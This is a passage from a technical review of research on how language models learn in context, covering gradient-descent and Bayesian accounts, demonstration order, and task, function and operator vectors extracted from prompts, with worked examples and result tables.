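The new weights depend on $D$ but not on $x$, so this definition is a strict form of the single-state test. Token patches don't meet it because they change with each query. The definition also excludes models that closely approximate gradient descent, although those would be interesting too.

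Some of the arguments against the hand-built weights are weaker. One is that LLaMA's real matrices look nothing like the hand-built key matrix, which would be more than 99.99% zeros at the size of LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights. But rotating the coordinates of the hidden states would fill in the zeros without changing what the layer computes. Another is that GPT-J's weights keep changing late in training while its in-context learning stays about equally good, so the ability doesn't depend on one exact set of weights. But many sets of weights could carry out the same algorithm.

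### The order of the demonstrations

Their main theoretical argument is that in-context learning can't be full-batch gradient descent, because a language model's output depends on the order of the demonstrations. If an algorithm meets the definition, reordering the demonstrations must change its result exactly as it changes the model's output. Full-batch gradient descent sums the gradients of all the examples, so reordering them doesn't change its result.

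Deutch and colleagues reply that one can apply gradient descent to one example at a time, as Dai and colleagues did. The result then depends on the order of the examples. Suppose a single weight starts at 0, the step size is 0.5, and the conflicting demonstrations are $(1,2)$ and $(1,4)$. In this order, they move the weight to 1 and then to 2.5. In reverse order, they move it to 2 and leave it there. One step on their average loss gives 1.5 in either order.

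Shen and colleagues tested optimisers that process examples singly or in small batches. They gave LLaMA-7B eight news classification demonstrations in ten orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied much more with prompting than with any form of training. But they trained for up to 200 passes over the demonstrations and measured only every 20 passes, whereas Dai and colleagues made a single pass. Sensitivity to order fell as training continued, so their test may understate the sensitivity of a single pass. Direct tests of single-pass or layer-causal gradient descent on newer models seem to be lacking.

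*Order Matters* (2025) finds that reordering a fixed set of examples in the prompt changes performance about as much as replacing the examples, and that a good order for one dataset rarely works well for another. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) finds that order matters less as the number of examples grows, except on reasoning tasks, where it matters more.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traces the effect of demonstration order to particular parts of the network. Reordering twelve demonstrations left the average result unchanged, but on half of the prompts it shifted the margin between answers by more than one nat, a factor of about 2.7 in the odds. Attention heads that read from the demonstrations gave more weight to the later ones, and 24 other components, which the paper calls brakes, cancelled this bias on average. With the brakes disabled, the model leaned towards whichever label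 came last.

Single-example gradient descent also favours late examples, as the jump to 2.5 shows. But a model that only retrieves entries from its prompt, weighting the nearest most heavily, would have the same bias. Order effects therefore rule out whole-batch gradient descent but don't show which of the remaining mechanisms the model uses.

### LLaMA-7B and its fine-tuned copies

Shen and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning on four classification datasets, with one to eight demonstrations. They fine-tuned either all of LLaMA-7B or only the value matrix of a single layer, where earlier work suggested that an implicit model might be located. They measured accuracy, how many of the ten most probable next tokens two models shared, and how similar the probabilities of the shared tokens were.

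A prompted model was more similar to the same model prompted with reordered demonstrations than to any of the fine-tuned models. The gap was about the same for models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights.

One of their controls weakens this result. Most pairs of models fine-tuned with different learning rates or for different numbers of passes also had little overlap, so low overlap between a prompted model and a fine-tuned one doesn't show that only one of them used gradient descent. The low overlap does show that prompting doesn't reproduce any of the particular fine-tuning runs they tried. They couldn't search every subset of weights for a better match, and they acknowledge that their universal hypothesis may be too strong.

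After fine-tuning on eight examples, LLaMA-7B classified 42% of news articles and 49% of SST-2 sentences correctly. With 512 examples, these figures rose to 69% and 75%, similar to the accuracy of prompting with far fewer demonstrations. Shen and colleagues suggest that a prompted model may recognise the task and use what it learned about the task in pretraining. Fine-tuning on eight examples tends to overfit.

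### Surprise and error signals

A more specific sign of gradient descent would be an update whose size depends on the error. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, looked for this in how language models repeat sentence structures. English speakers can say "gave the child the ball" or "gave the ball to the child", and each verb has its usual form. People who have just read one form tend to use it again, and the effect is stronger when the form was unusual for its verb. The researchers found the same pattern in language models and took it as evidence of an implicit error-driven process.

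Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, then took vectors from inside Llama models during runs with example sentences and added them to runs without any. The vectors made the models favour the right structure and contained information about how surprising the examples had been. But the models didn't use this information when producing their output, so the vectors didn't reproduce the stronger effect of surprising examples. Other parts of the original computation may still use an error signal. Even if the vectors had reproduced the effect, it wouldn't prove gradient descent, because a learner that updates probabilities by Bayes' rule would also change more after a surprise.

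### Choosing among known tasks

Xie and colleagues proposed a Bayesian account in 2021. As Shen and colleagues summarise it, the model uses the demonstrations to infer which of the tasks or concepts it learned in pretraining is the relevant one. If $z$ stands for a possible task, the prediction is

$$p(\text{answer}\mid D,\text{query})=\sum_z p(\text{answer}\mid z,\text{query})\;p(z\mid D),$$

ignoring what the query itself reveals about the task. The first factor is how the model would answer if it knew the task, and the second is how probable the task is given the demonstrations.

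Our capitals prompt is actually ambiguous, because Tokyo and Santiago are also the largest cities in their countries. Say pretraining has made "capital" four times as probable as "largest city", so that the probabilities start at 0.8 and 0.2. Both demonstrations fit both tasks equally well, so nothing changes. Now add "Turkey: Ankara", and suppose this has probability 0.9 under "capital" and 0.01 under "largest city", which would favour Istanbul. The probability of "capital" rises to

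$$\frac{0.8\times0.9}{0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.01}\approx0.997.$$

For the query "Australia", the model should now answer "Canberra" and not "Sydney". No stored fact about Turkey or Australia has changed.

The order effects in language models count against exact Bayesian inference as much as against whole-batch gradient descent. If the demonstrations are independent given the task, exact Bayesian inference multiplies their probabilities, so their order doesn't matter. Defenders of either account can say that the model only approximates it.

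The two accounts also overlap. For linear regression with normally distributed weights and noise, the Bayesian prediction matches that of ridge regression, and gradient descent can compute it. A model could fit both descriptions, because gradient descent is a procedure and Bayesian inference specifies what the answer should be. The accounts differ on what the prompt can add. A model with a limited list of tasks can only use the prompt to select one of them, but a model that can fit any linear rule can use the prompt to fit one that did not appear in its training data.

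In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) explain why ordinary training would produce this kind of inference. If the training texts come from several sources, then to predict the next token as well as possible, a model must infer from the earlier tokens which source the text comes from. Its loss should therefore fall as the context gets longer, even without training on sets of demonstrations. How fast it falls for one task depends on all the other tasks in the training data. Their argument doesn't depend on the architecture, but it covers only contexts like those in training and doesn't explain how a transformer carries out the inference.

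### Demonstrations with random labels

If a model only has to recognise a task, the answers in the demonstrations may not need to be right. The prompt "Japan: Santiago, Chile: Tokyo, Egypt:" still looks like a list of countries and capitals. A gradient step on those pairs would instead move the model towards false answers.

Min and colleagues (2022) gave models demonstrations with random labels. Dherin and colleagues cite them as finding no dramatic loss of performance, which supports the idea that the prompt retrieves an existing ability. But *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) cites the same study as showing that the match between inputs and labels significantly affects performance. The summaries differ in emphasis but are compatible, since a drop can be significant without being dramatic.

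The random-label result can't hold for every task. Random labels leave the texts, the format and the list of possible answers in place, which may be enough for a model to identify sentiment classification. But a model can learn an invented rule only from the pairing of inputs and labels, which random labels destroy. According to Shen and colleagues, later work by Pan and colleagues separated recognising a task from learning one. A small drop in performance with random labels suggests that recognition was enough for that task, but the model may still use correct labels when it needs them.

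Narnoli and Surdeanu's own experiments support the same conclusion. They compared three language models with two simple classifiers given the same demonstrations: logistic regression, which learns by gradient descent, and a method that takes a vote among the demonstrations most similar to the query. On news topic classification, all five performed about equally well. Overall, the language models agreed slightly more with the voting method than with logistic regression, though logistic regression was the only gradient-based method tested and is very simple. On SST-2, a sentiment dataset, GPT-4o-mini was 92% accurate with either one demonstration or thirty, while the voting method improved from 68% to 73%. GPT-4o-mini could evidently classify sentiment already. On another dataset, though, more demonstrations raised its accuracy from 58% to 74%, so demonstrations can do more than indicate which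 task to perform.

### From few tasks to many

Selection is easier to distinguish from learning when we know exactly which tasks a model was trained on. Suppose a model trained only on the rules $y=x$ and $y=4x$, with noise of variance 1, receives the demonstrations $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$. The first rule fits them much better, so a model that selects a known rule will assign almost all the probability to $y=x$ and answer 3 for the query 3, whereas a model that learns from the demonstrations will find something close to $y=2x$ and answer about 6.

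Raventós and colleagues reported that regression models of this type stop merely choosing among their training tasks once the diversity of those tasks passes a threshold. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) reports a similar transition on three kinds of data: rolls of biased dice, linear regression, and sequences in which each token depends on the one before. Three main tasks made up 90% of the training data, and a varying number of minor tasks shared the other 10%. The models behaved more like Bayesian selectors when there were few minor tasks or early in training, but moved towards methods that also work on new tasks when there were many minor tasks and training was longer.

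The transition seems to depend on how often each task comes up in training. The minor tasks together always had the same 10% of the data, so adding more of them left less for each. When Yan and colleagues kept the amount of data per minor task constant, the transition disappeared over the range they could test. A lack of room to store so many tasks doesn't seem to explain the transition, since making the models wider only delayed it.

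Selection and learning can also coexist in a single model. On familiar tasks, its hidden states were mixtures of a few task vectors, one per task, and the proportions of the mixture closely followed the exact Bayesian probabilities. On new tasks, the relevant information lay in directions almost at right angles to these vectors. Yan and colleagues removed each set of directions from the hidden states and measured how much of the benefit of context was lost:

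| Training data | Known-task directions removed: loss on known / new tasks | New-task directions removed: loss on known / new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% / 12% | 4% / 96% |
| Regression | 84% / −1% | 3% / 85% |
| Token sequences | 132% / 13% | 2% / 100% |

A figure above 100% means the model did worse than it would have without using the context. When random directions were removed, the figure was only 2 to 3%. These results are good evidence that the two modes rely on different internal states, because damaging either mode left the other nearly intact.

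For pretrained language models, the evidence is less direct. In 12 models with up to 8 billion weights, Yan and colleagues compared familiar word tasks, such as English to French, with versions that applied an unnatural change to the input or the answer. As demonstrations accumulated, the hidden states for familiar tasks approached the corresponding task vector, while those for altered tasks stayed almost at right angles to all the task vectors. Gemma-3-4B was an exception. In another experiment, they gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 statements by one of three personas, and the share of that persona's vector rose from one third to 0.95. They didn't intervene on hidden states in these models. Nobody knows the full list of tasks in the models' training data, so an altered task may have been partly familiar, and the exact Bayesian probabilities aren't available for comparison.

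### A rule that was already in the weights

If a prompt selects a task, the task's rule does act like a weight, but the model learned that rule in training and the prompt only selects it. On the Bayesian account, this selection could pass the single-state test because the posterior over tasks, $p(z\mid D)$, is the same for Egypt and Peru, so the task can be selected before the query arrives. This requires no change to the weights and no computation that resembles a gradient step.

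Selection would also explain why a short instruction can replace many examples. Choosing one task out of a million takes only about 20 bits of information, and "Map a country to its capital" may provide them as well as a list of countries and their capitals does. But the experiments on gradient descent and on the two modes used demonstrations or other samples from a task, so they don't show that instructions work by selection.

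The idea that a prompt selects a known task explains something only if we can identify the known tasks independently of the prompt, as Yan and colleagues could in their small models. A model's stored weights determine its answer to every possible prompt, so in a sense everything it can do was there before the prompt arrived. Without an independent way to identify the known tasks, any success on a new task could count as the selection of a known one we hadn't noticed.

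Selection explains combinations of rules less easily. A model may have separate routines for capitals and currencies, but an instruction to give the currency for African countries and the capital for all others requires both routines and a condition for choosing between them. Training is unlikely to have supplied a routine for every such combination, so a model that follows many of them must be doing more than selecting a known routine. It could, for example, keep the condition available as a premise and check each country against it.

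## Task vectors and function vectors extracted from demonstrations

If demonstrations mainly identify which known task a model should do, a small internal state might replace them. In 2023, two groups independently found that a single vector is often enough. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, copied one hidden state from a run with demonstrations into a run without any. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* describes a vector built from the outputs of a few attention heads. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found many tasks for which one vector isn't enough.

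### A hidden state in place of the demonstrations

Hendel and colleagues asked whether a model's answer has the form

$$\text{answer} = f(x;\,\theta(S)),$$

where $S$ stands for the demonstrations, $x$ for the query and $\theta(S)$ for a vector computed from the demonstrations alone. A vector like this would pass the single-state test because it doesn't depend on $x$, and the removal test because $f$ has no access to $S$. An ordinary forward pass guarantees neither, since the last token can attend to both the demonstrations and the query at every layer. The researchers therefore split the work between two runs:

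1. Run the model on the demonstrations and a dummy query, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. Save the hidden state of the last arrow after some layer $L$. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on the real query alone, "Corn →".
4. At layer $L$, overwrite the arrow's hidden state with the saved one and let the remaining layers finish.

If the vector contains the task, the model should answer "Yellow". Overwriting also erases any information about corn already stored at the arrow, so the later layers have to retrieve it again from the token "Corn". Blocking attention to the query in the first run, instead of using a dummy query, led to poor performance.

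The researchers tried this on 18 tasks with one-token answers, such as country to capital, French to English, singular to plural, and the next letter of the alphabet. They used seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights. They chose the best $L$ for each model on separate data, and it was always an intermediate layer. With the vector, the models kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with ordinary prompting. With neither demonstrations nor a vector, they reached 10 to 20%.

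In an ordinary run, however, the last token could still attend to the demonstrations after layer $L$. To test whether it does, Hendel and colleagues left the demonstrations for one task in the prompt and inserted the task vector for another.

| Task of the demonstrations | Task of the inserted vector | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, no vector | Accuracy on the vector's task, with the vector |
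|---|---|---|---|
| next letter | to uppercase | 92% | 77% |
| last item of a list | first item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| present to past | present to gerund | 96% | 95% |

The model mostly followed the vector. But the test somewhat favored the vector, because inserting it also erased the information about the demonstrated task that had accumulated at the arrow token. The demonstrations could then affect the output only through what later layers read from them afresh, which was apparently not much for these three pairs of simple tasks. By the middle of the network, the last token's hidden state already contains most of the task information the model needs.

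### Ten attention heads out of 448

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* starts from a similar experiment. The researchers averaged the last token's hidden state over many antonym prompts and added the average at layer 12 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, while it processed a new word on its own. GPT-J then produced the antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a more effective vector, they looked for the attention heads that bring the task to the last token:

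1. For each head, average its output at the last token over many prompts with correct demonstrations of a task.
2. Run the model on a prompt with shuffled answers, such as "Japan: Santiago, Chile: Tokyo, Egypt:", and record the probability of "Cairo".
3. Run it again, but replace this one head's output with the average from step 1. The head's causal effect is the rise in the probability of "Cairo".
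4. Average this effect over many prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the largest effects.
5. For each task, add up the average outputs of the chosen heads.

With $\bar a_j^{\,t}$ for the average output of head $j$ on task $t$, the function vector is

$$v_t = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{chosen heads}} \bar a_j^{\,t}.$$

The researchers kept 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B, the largest model they tested. They used the same heads for all tasks, and only the heads' average outputs differ from task to task. In GPT-J, these heads attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations.

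The researchers then added each vector to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the network. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, English to French, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | Shuffled answers, without → with the vector | Query alone, without → with the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% → 90.8% | 5.5% → 57.5% |
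| GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) | 32.5% → 90.7% | 6.7% → 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% → 96.5% | 8.2% → 83.8% |

These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of the prompt's benefit the vector recovers. The vector does much better when the prompt still contains a list of pairs, even if the answers in it are wrong. Such a list presumably shows the model the form of the answer, so the vector doesn't have to supply it. For capitals, GPT-J reached 83.2% on the query alone.

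The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym of x within five tokens in 0.3% of cases without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it. The English-to-French vector made it complete "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours". Sometimes the model went on to translate the rest of the sentence, although every demonstration had translated only a single word.

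Adding the same vector in a late layer has little effect. If the vector only pushed the output towards certain words, adding it late should work as well as adding it early. Its effect therefore seems to depend on later layers. The researchers conclude that the vector triggers a procedure that the model carries out, rather than performing the task itself.

They also tried to combine tasks by adding and subtracting vectors. For a list such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", they formed

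$$v_{\text{capital of last}} = v_{\text{copy last}} + v_{\text{capital of first}} - v_{\text{copy first}}.$$

With this vector, GPT-J gave the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% for ten demonstrations of the combined task and 15% for a vector extracted from such demonstrations. But the same arithmetic for translating the last word into French worked only 6% of the time, compared with 45% for demonstrations. These results show that some task vectors have separable parts, which is a little like the flexible use we expect of a premise. However, the researchers combined the parts themselves, while the flexible-use test is whether the model can combine them.

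### A vector added to every input is a bias

The function vector can be written into the model's weights exactly. Adding a fixed vector $v$ to the output of a transformer block, $h_{\text{new}}$, gives

$$h_{\text{new}} + v = a + W_2\max(0,\,W_1a+b_1) + (b_2+v),$$

which is the output of the same block with its bias changed from $b_2$ to $b_2+v$. The two are equal for every input, without any approximation, and an engineer who saved the new bias would have a model that carries the change into every later conversation. In a model of GPT-3's size, the change would consist of 12,288 numbers. If the block has no bias, the engineer can add one.

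However, a bias acts on every token, while the experiments add the vector only at the last token of the prompt and, in ordinary sentences, at each token the model generates after that. The changed bias would match the experiments exactly only if it switched on at the last token of the prompt. A permanent change would also affect how the model processes the earlier tokens, and the results above don't show whether the model would still do the task.

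The equation is true of any vector, including random noise, so by itself it is as uninformative as the existence of a token patch. The informative result is that one $v$ works for many queries, as a changed bias did in the two-by-two example, where the prompt added the same $(0,2)$ every time. The function vector's success means that, for simple tasks, real prompts behave somewhat like that example, in that much of what the demonstrations contribute is the same whether the query is Egypt or Peru.

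Hendel's task vector overwrites the hidden state, so it doesn't correspond to a bias, which can only add to that state. It is more like the vector stored for an extra vocabulary word that means roughly "give the capital", except that it enters in the middle of the network. Hendel and colleagues compare it to soft prompts, which are trained vectors used in the prompt in place of words.

Even if a task vector exactly matches a parameter, that doesn't settle whether the rule it encodes acts as a weight or as an input. A word's embedding is also a parameter, but the word "capital" in a prompt is clearly an input. A changed bias applies to every input, as a weight does, but later layers may still process what it adds as they would an instruction.

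### What goes into the vector

Decoding a vector into words as if it came from the last layer can show what it contains. For the capitals task, the top words for LLaMA-13B's task vector include "Paris", "capital", "cities" and "administrative", even though no prompt in the experiment contained "capital". The top words for GPT-J's function vector are "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", which are examples of answers rather than a description of the task.

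The vector contains more than these words. The function-vector researchers built new vectors that decode to the same top 100 words with the same probabilities. On the query alone, the new vectors worked 58% of the time for capitals, compared with 83% for the original, and 5% of the time for antonyms, compared with 48%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied how much each demonstration contributes. They let the last token attend only to one demonstration and the query, and extracted a function vector from this restricted run. After doing this for each demonstration, they tried to rebuild the vector for the full prompt as a weighted sum,

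$$v \approx w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_nv_n,$$

with one weight for each position in the prompt and the same weights for a whole batch of prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the average cosine between the sum and the real vector was at least 0.925. When the researchers inserted the sums into runs without demonstrations, they recovered most of the real vectors' effect.

In an ordinary prompt, the weights are usually larger for later demonstrations. But if some demonstrations fit several tasks, the heads attend more to the ones that fit only one. Among our examples, "Turkey: Ankara" would count for more than "Japan: Tokyo", since Tokyo is also Japan's largest city. In one set of prompts with ten demonstrations, the three unambiguous ones received 32% of the attention when the demonstrations couldn't attend to one another, and 61% when they could.

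This differs from the gradient step that small transformers learn on regression problems, where a demonstration counts for more when its input resembles the query, since its weight is the dot product $x_i^Tx_q$. In the function-vector heads, a demonstration counts for more when it helps to identify the task. Replacing the query in ambiguous prompts mostly changed how much total attention the demonstrations received, while replacing the demonstrations changed how that attention was divided among them, except in capitalisation tasks, where the query mattered more. This helps explain how one vector can work for every query, because the heads weight demonstrations mainly by how well they identify the task, not by how similar they are to the query.

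But the vector also reflects the format of the prompt. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights on seven relations, including antonyms and past tenses, in three formats: English word pairs, word pairs in another language, and English multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, function vectors from word pairs were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question were very similar even for different relations, with an average cosine of 0.90.

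Cosine similarity mostly reflects the largest part of each vector, so this comparison could miss a small shared part that represents "antonym". But the format each vector was extracted from also affected the model's output. The researchers gave Llama prompts that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended in "salty →", where it would normally start to write the French word "salé". The antonym vector from English pairs raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French pairs instead favoured tokens that begin French words for "sweet", and the vector from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

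They also built "concept vectors" from a different set of heads, chosen because their outputs were similar for the same relation in any format. Only a few heads ranked in the top 20 on both measures. In the "salty" example, the antonym concept vectors from all three formats raised the probability of "sweet", by 49, 54 and 35 points. In general, though, concept vectors had smaller effects, and they did almost nothing when the prompt contained only a query. So these models do have a more abstract representation of the relation, but it isn't the main driver of their answers. A function vector is closer to an instruction to continue a particular kind of list in a particular way than to a representation of the relation alone.

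The earlier tests on GPT-J gave some evidence of this. The vectors' average accuracy on prompts containing only the query was 57.5% with the original template and 40.0% with 20 others, which differed mainly in their prefixes and separators.

### Two-way rules and multi-step tasks

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, found that a single vector mostly fails to convey one kind of task that is easy to demonstrate. They combined a mapping with its inverse, as in the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the right answer is "d". The table shows LLaMA-7B's accuracy with ten demonstrations and with a task vector extracted from them.

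| Pair | One direction | Opposite direction | Both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowercase and uppercase | 100% / 91% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 55% |
| present and gerund | 99% / 95% | 100% / 97% | 80% / 41% |
| singular and plural | 88% / 78% | 94% / 89% | 76% / 51% |
| English and French | 83% / 84% | 82% / 70% | 54% / 35% |

With the vector for mixed letters, the model usually found the right letter but not the right case.

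Their explanation is that a task vector acts like a single demonstration, formed as a weighted sum of the original ones. In a simplified transformer with linear attention, one demonstration $(x,y)$ gives the model the weight matrix $yx^T$, which has rank one. Suppose a rank-one matrix $W = uv^T$ turns $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$. Since all its outputs are multiples of $u$, we have $x = cy$ for some number $c$. Then

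$$y = Wx = c\,Wy = cx = c^2y,$$

so $c$ must be 1 or −1. The matrix can copy its input or reverse its sign, but it can't carry out any other two-way mapping. The vectors did work for copying letters (98%) and fairly well for antonyms (73%, compared with 83% for demonstrations), which Dong and colleagues treat as the case of a reversed sign.

The two exceptions fit the argument well, but taken literally, it would also rule out one-way capitalisation, which the task vector gets right 91% of the time. A rank-one matrix can only output multiples of $u$, so it can't turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B" unless the vectors for "A" and "B" lie on the same line. LLaMA must therefore do more with the task vector than multiply the query by a rank-one matrix, presumably by using information about letters stored in its later layers.

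The failures might instead reflect how familiar the tasks are. Copying a letter and giving an antonym are common tasks with their own names, whereas very little text involves translating each French word into English and each English word into French. A vector that triggers a known routine would then work for the common tasks and fail for the mixed ones. This is a guess, since the researchers didn't measure familiarity.

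Most of the early studies used short, simple tasks. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, built a set of 3,096 tasks from a public collection of instructions, each with at least 30 input-output pairs. They extracted task vectors from Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B using six demonstrations and a dummy query, and had a language model grade the answers from 0 to 10. The vectors worked well on only a small subset of the tasks. Answers consistently scored higher for being the right type than for being correct.

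Most of the tasks the vectors handled successfully took a single step, such as translating a sentence into French, putting a topic into one of four categories, or turning "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water". The vectors typically failed when the answer had several parts. With a vector in place of the demonstrations, Llama repeated the items in "Banana, Pen, Shark" in various orders instead of giving the type of each. It labelled all three when the demonstrations were in the prompt.

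To find out what was missing, the researchers used a task in which the model turns a car advertisement into a short record of the car's colour, city and model. They saved the hidden states at each step of the last demonstration's answer and inserted them at the matching steps of a new answer. For example, when they inserted the state from just before the word "green" where the new record needed a colour, the model wrote "gray", the colour in the new advertisement. The saved state evidently contained something like "now give the colour" rather than the word "green".

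Over 100 advertisements, these step-by-step vectors raised the average probability of the right colour from 0.02 to 0.61, of the right city from 0.54 to 0.93, and of the right model from 0.39 to 0.83. A single task vector at the start of the answer changed none of these by more than 0.01. The step-by-step vectors still pass the single-state test as a set, because they all come from a demonstration that the model processed before the new advertisement. But the experimenter had to insert each one at the right moment, whereas in an ordinary run the model has to track the timing itself.

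### Scaling as well as adding

The function vector only adds something to the hidden state. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, show that demonstrations have a second effect on each attention head. Softmax shares always add up to 1, so any attention that goes to the demonstrations is lost to the other tokens. Let $u'$ be what the head would output if it couldn't see the demonstrations, $w$ the share of attention that remains for the other tokens, and $b$ the demonstrations' values, weighted by their shares. Then the head outputs

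$$u = w\,u' + b.$$

For example, if the demonstrations take 70% of the attention, the head keeps only 0.3 of its usual output and adds $b$ to it.

Like a token patch, this formula is exact for any prompt and any weights. We can also read it as a change of parameters, in which $w$ rescales the output matrix $W_O$ and $b$ changes the bias. But $w$ and $b$ depend on the query, so the exact version fails the single-state test for the same reason as the token patch. Xiong and colleagues therefore average $w$ and $b$ over a set of sample queries for each head, layer and position in the prompt. They apply the resulting "task operator" to new queries without demonstrations. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-8B. Every method uses eight demonstrations.

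| Method | Translation | Uppercase | Reverse | Deduplicate | GSM8K (maths problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 58.8% |
| Task vector | 49.2% | 94.5% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 73.7% |
| Function vector | 36.7% | 98.4% | 21.1% | 57.0% | 63.6% |
| Task operator | 67.2% | 100% | 60.2% | 65.6% | 78.6% |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 68.8% | 100% | 67.2% | 76.6% | 90.8% |

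The operator's advantage is largest for reversing, where the answer depends on the whole input. This is partly because the operator acts in more places. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, limiting the operator to the fixed parts of the prompt, such as separators, made no difference to translation but cut accuracy on reversing from 39% to 8%.

Xiong and colleagues also tested the two parts of the operator separately in Qwen3-4B, at the same fixed positions, after refitting each part to work without the other. With only the scaling or only the added vectors, accuracy on translation, uppercase and the other non-reasoning tasks fell to zero. A changed bias can still convey a task, since a function vector, which is just an added vector, reached 94.5% on uppercase in the same model. The test therefore shows only that this particular set of additions, made to every head at every layer, fails without the scaling.

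The operator is also much larger than a single vector, since it contains an added vector for every layer at each of many positions, as well as the scaling factors. This makes its success less surprising, because the more an experimenter saves, the closer the saved state gets to the demonstrations' complete keys and values, which pass the removal test perfectly. However, the operator adds the same vectors for every query, whereas attention can read stored keys and values differently for each one.

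### New rules and known ones

The model could already do most of the tasks that a single vector conveys well, such as naming capitals, so the vector may only have to trigger them. This agrees with the view that prompts select known tasks. To test whether a vector can also carry a new rule, we need tasks that only the prompt defines.

*Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares familiar tasks with rules for sorting inputs into two classes. Under one rule, the answer is 1 if a string has more than five characters and 0 otherwise, so the prompt might read "cat is 0. monkeys is 1. dog is". A single demonstration isn't enough to determine the cutoff.

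The researchers tested a single task vector, taken from the position just before the answer to the query. They also tested "local task vectors", the hidden states at the demonstrations' answer tokens, by inserting one for each demonstration into a prompt with different inputs and random answers. For each vector, the table gives the better result from the two main extraction methods, which use either one prompt or an average over many. Guessing between 0 and 1 would be right half the time.

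| Task | Model | Demonstrations | Single vector | Local vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | LLaMA-7B | 86% | 92% | 83% |
| Country to capital | Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| String longer than five (random letters) | LLaMA-7B | 80% | 56% | 65% |
| String longer than five (random letters) | Qwen2.5-7B | 86% | 63% | 72% |
| Second number at least as large as the first, 16 demonstrations | LLaMA-7B | 67% | 53% | 55% |
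| Second number at least as large as the first, 16 demonstrations | Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 57% | 67% |

The single vector passed the removal test for capitals but came close to failing it for the sorting rules. When it failed, the model often answered with something other than 0 or 1. Local vectors did better on the sorting rules but still lost much of the demonstrations' benefit, and on LLaMA-7B's number task they barely beat guessing.

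Erasing the hidden states at the answer tokens also affected the two kinds of task differently. For capitals, the model did well until the researchers had erased all of them, as if any one demonstration were enough to identify the task. For string length, accuracy fell gradually as they erased more, which would make sense if each demonstration gives different information about the boundary.

The contrast between known and new rules isn't perfect. With Vicuna-7B, a single averaged vector reached 80% on the number task, while demonstrations reached only 58%. Zheng and colleagues say they don't know why neither kind of vector works consistently across models, and they treat their two groups of tasks as a practical distinction, not a complete classification. The sorting rules aren't entirely new either, since a model's training text will have included both string lengths and comparisons between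 numbers, but that training doesn't determine which of these the labels 0 and 1 stand for.

A vector can carry a new rule in a model trained for that purpose. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained three-layer transformers from scratch on linear functions of six inputs, with a newly drawn function in every prompt. They saved a hidden state after a set of demonstrations, before the query, and inserted it into a run with only the query. The average squared error was about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for random predictions. The functions clustered around six typical ones, so recognizing the cluster could explain part of this result, but functions varied too much within each cluster for that alone to produce such a low error. The vector must have contained some of the particular function's coefficients.

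Even so, the vectors were noisy, and the models did better with the demonstrations than with the vectors. In deeper models, the task was usually harder to find in any one hidden state. The vectors also appeared only with certain prompt formats. When Yang and colleagues put a separator between each input and its output, as Hendel's prompts do, they found no sign of the vectors.

They then added a term to the training loss that rewards the model for answering correctly from the vector alone, after which the vector worked about as well as the full set of demonstrations. A single hidden state can therefore hold a new rule of this simple kind, but ordinary training does little to make the model store the whole rule there, because the demonstrations are still in the prompt when the model answers.

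## Vectors extracted from rules stated in words

The task vectors and function vectors discussed so far all come from demonstrations. The prompt "Map a country to its capital. Egypt:" contains no demonstrations, but the model still answers "Cairo", so it must get the task from the instruction. Davidson and colleagues adapted function vectors to such prompts to test whether an instruction also produces a compact state, and whether it is the same state that demonstrations produce.

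### Replacing an instruction with unrelated text

The original method takes a prompt whose demonstrations have shuffled answers and tests which attention heads can repair it. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues replaced it with text that has nothing to do with the task but is about as long and, according to the model, about as probable. In place of "Country to capital city correlation", for example, the model might receive:

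- tokens sampled from the model itself, such as "ields Plug AD Allman"
- the start of a Wikipedia passage, such as "A major German defensive position"
- an instruction for a different task, such as "Translate to a comparable term"

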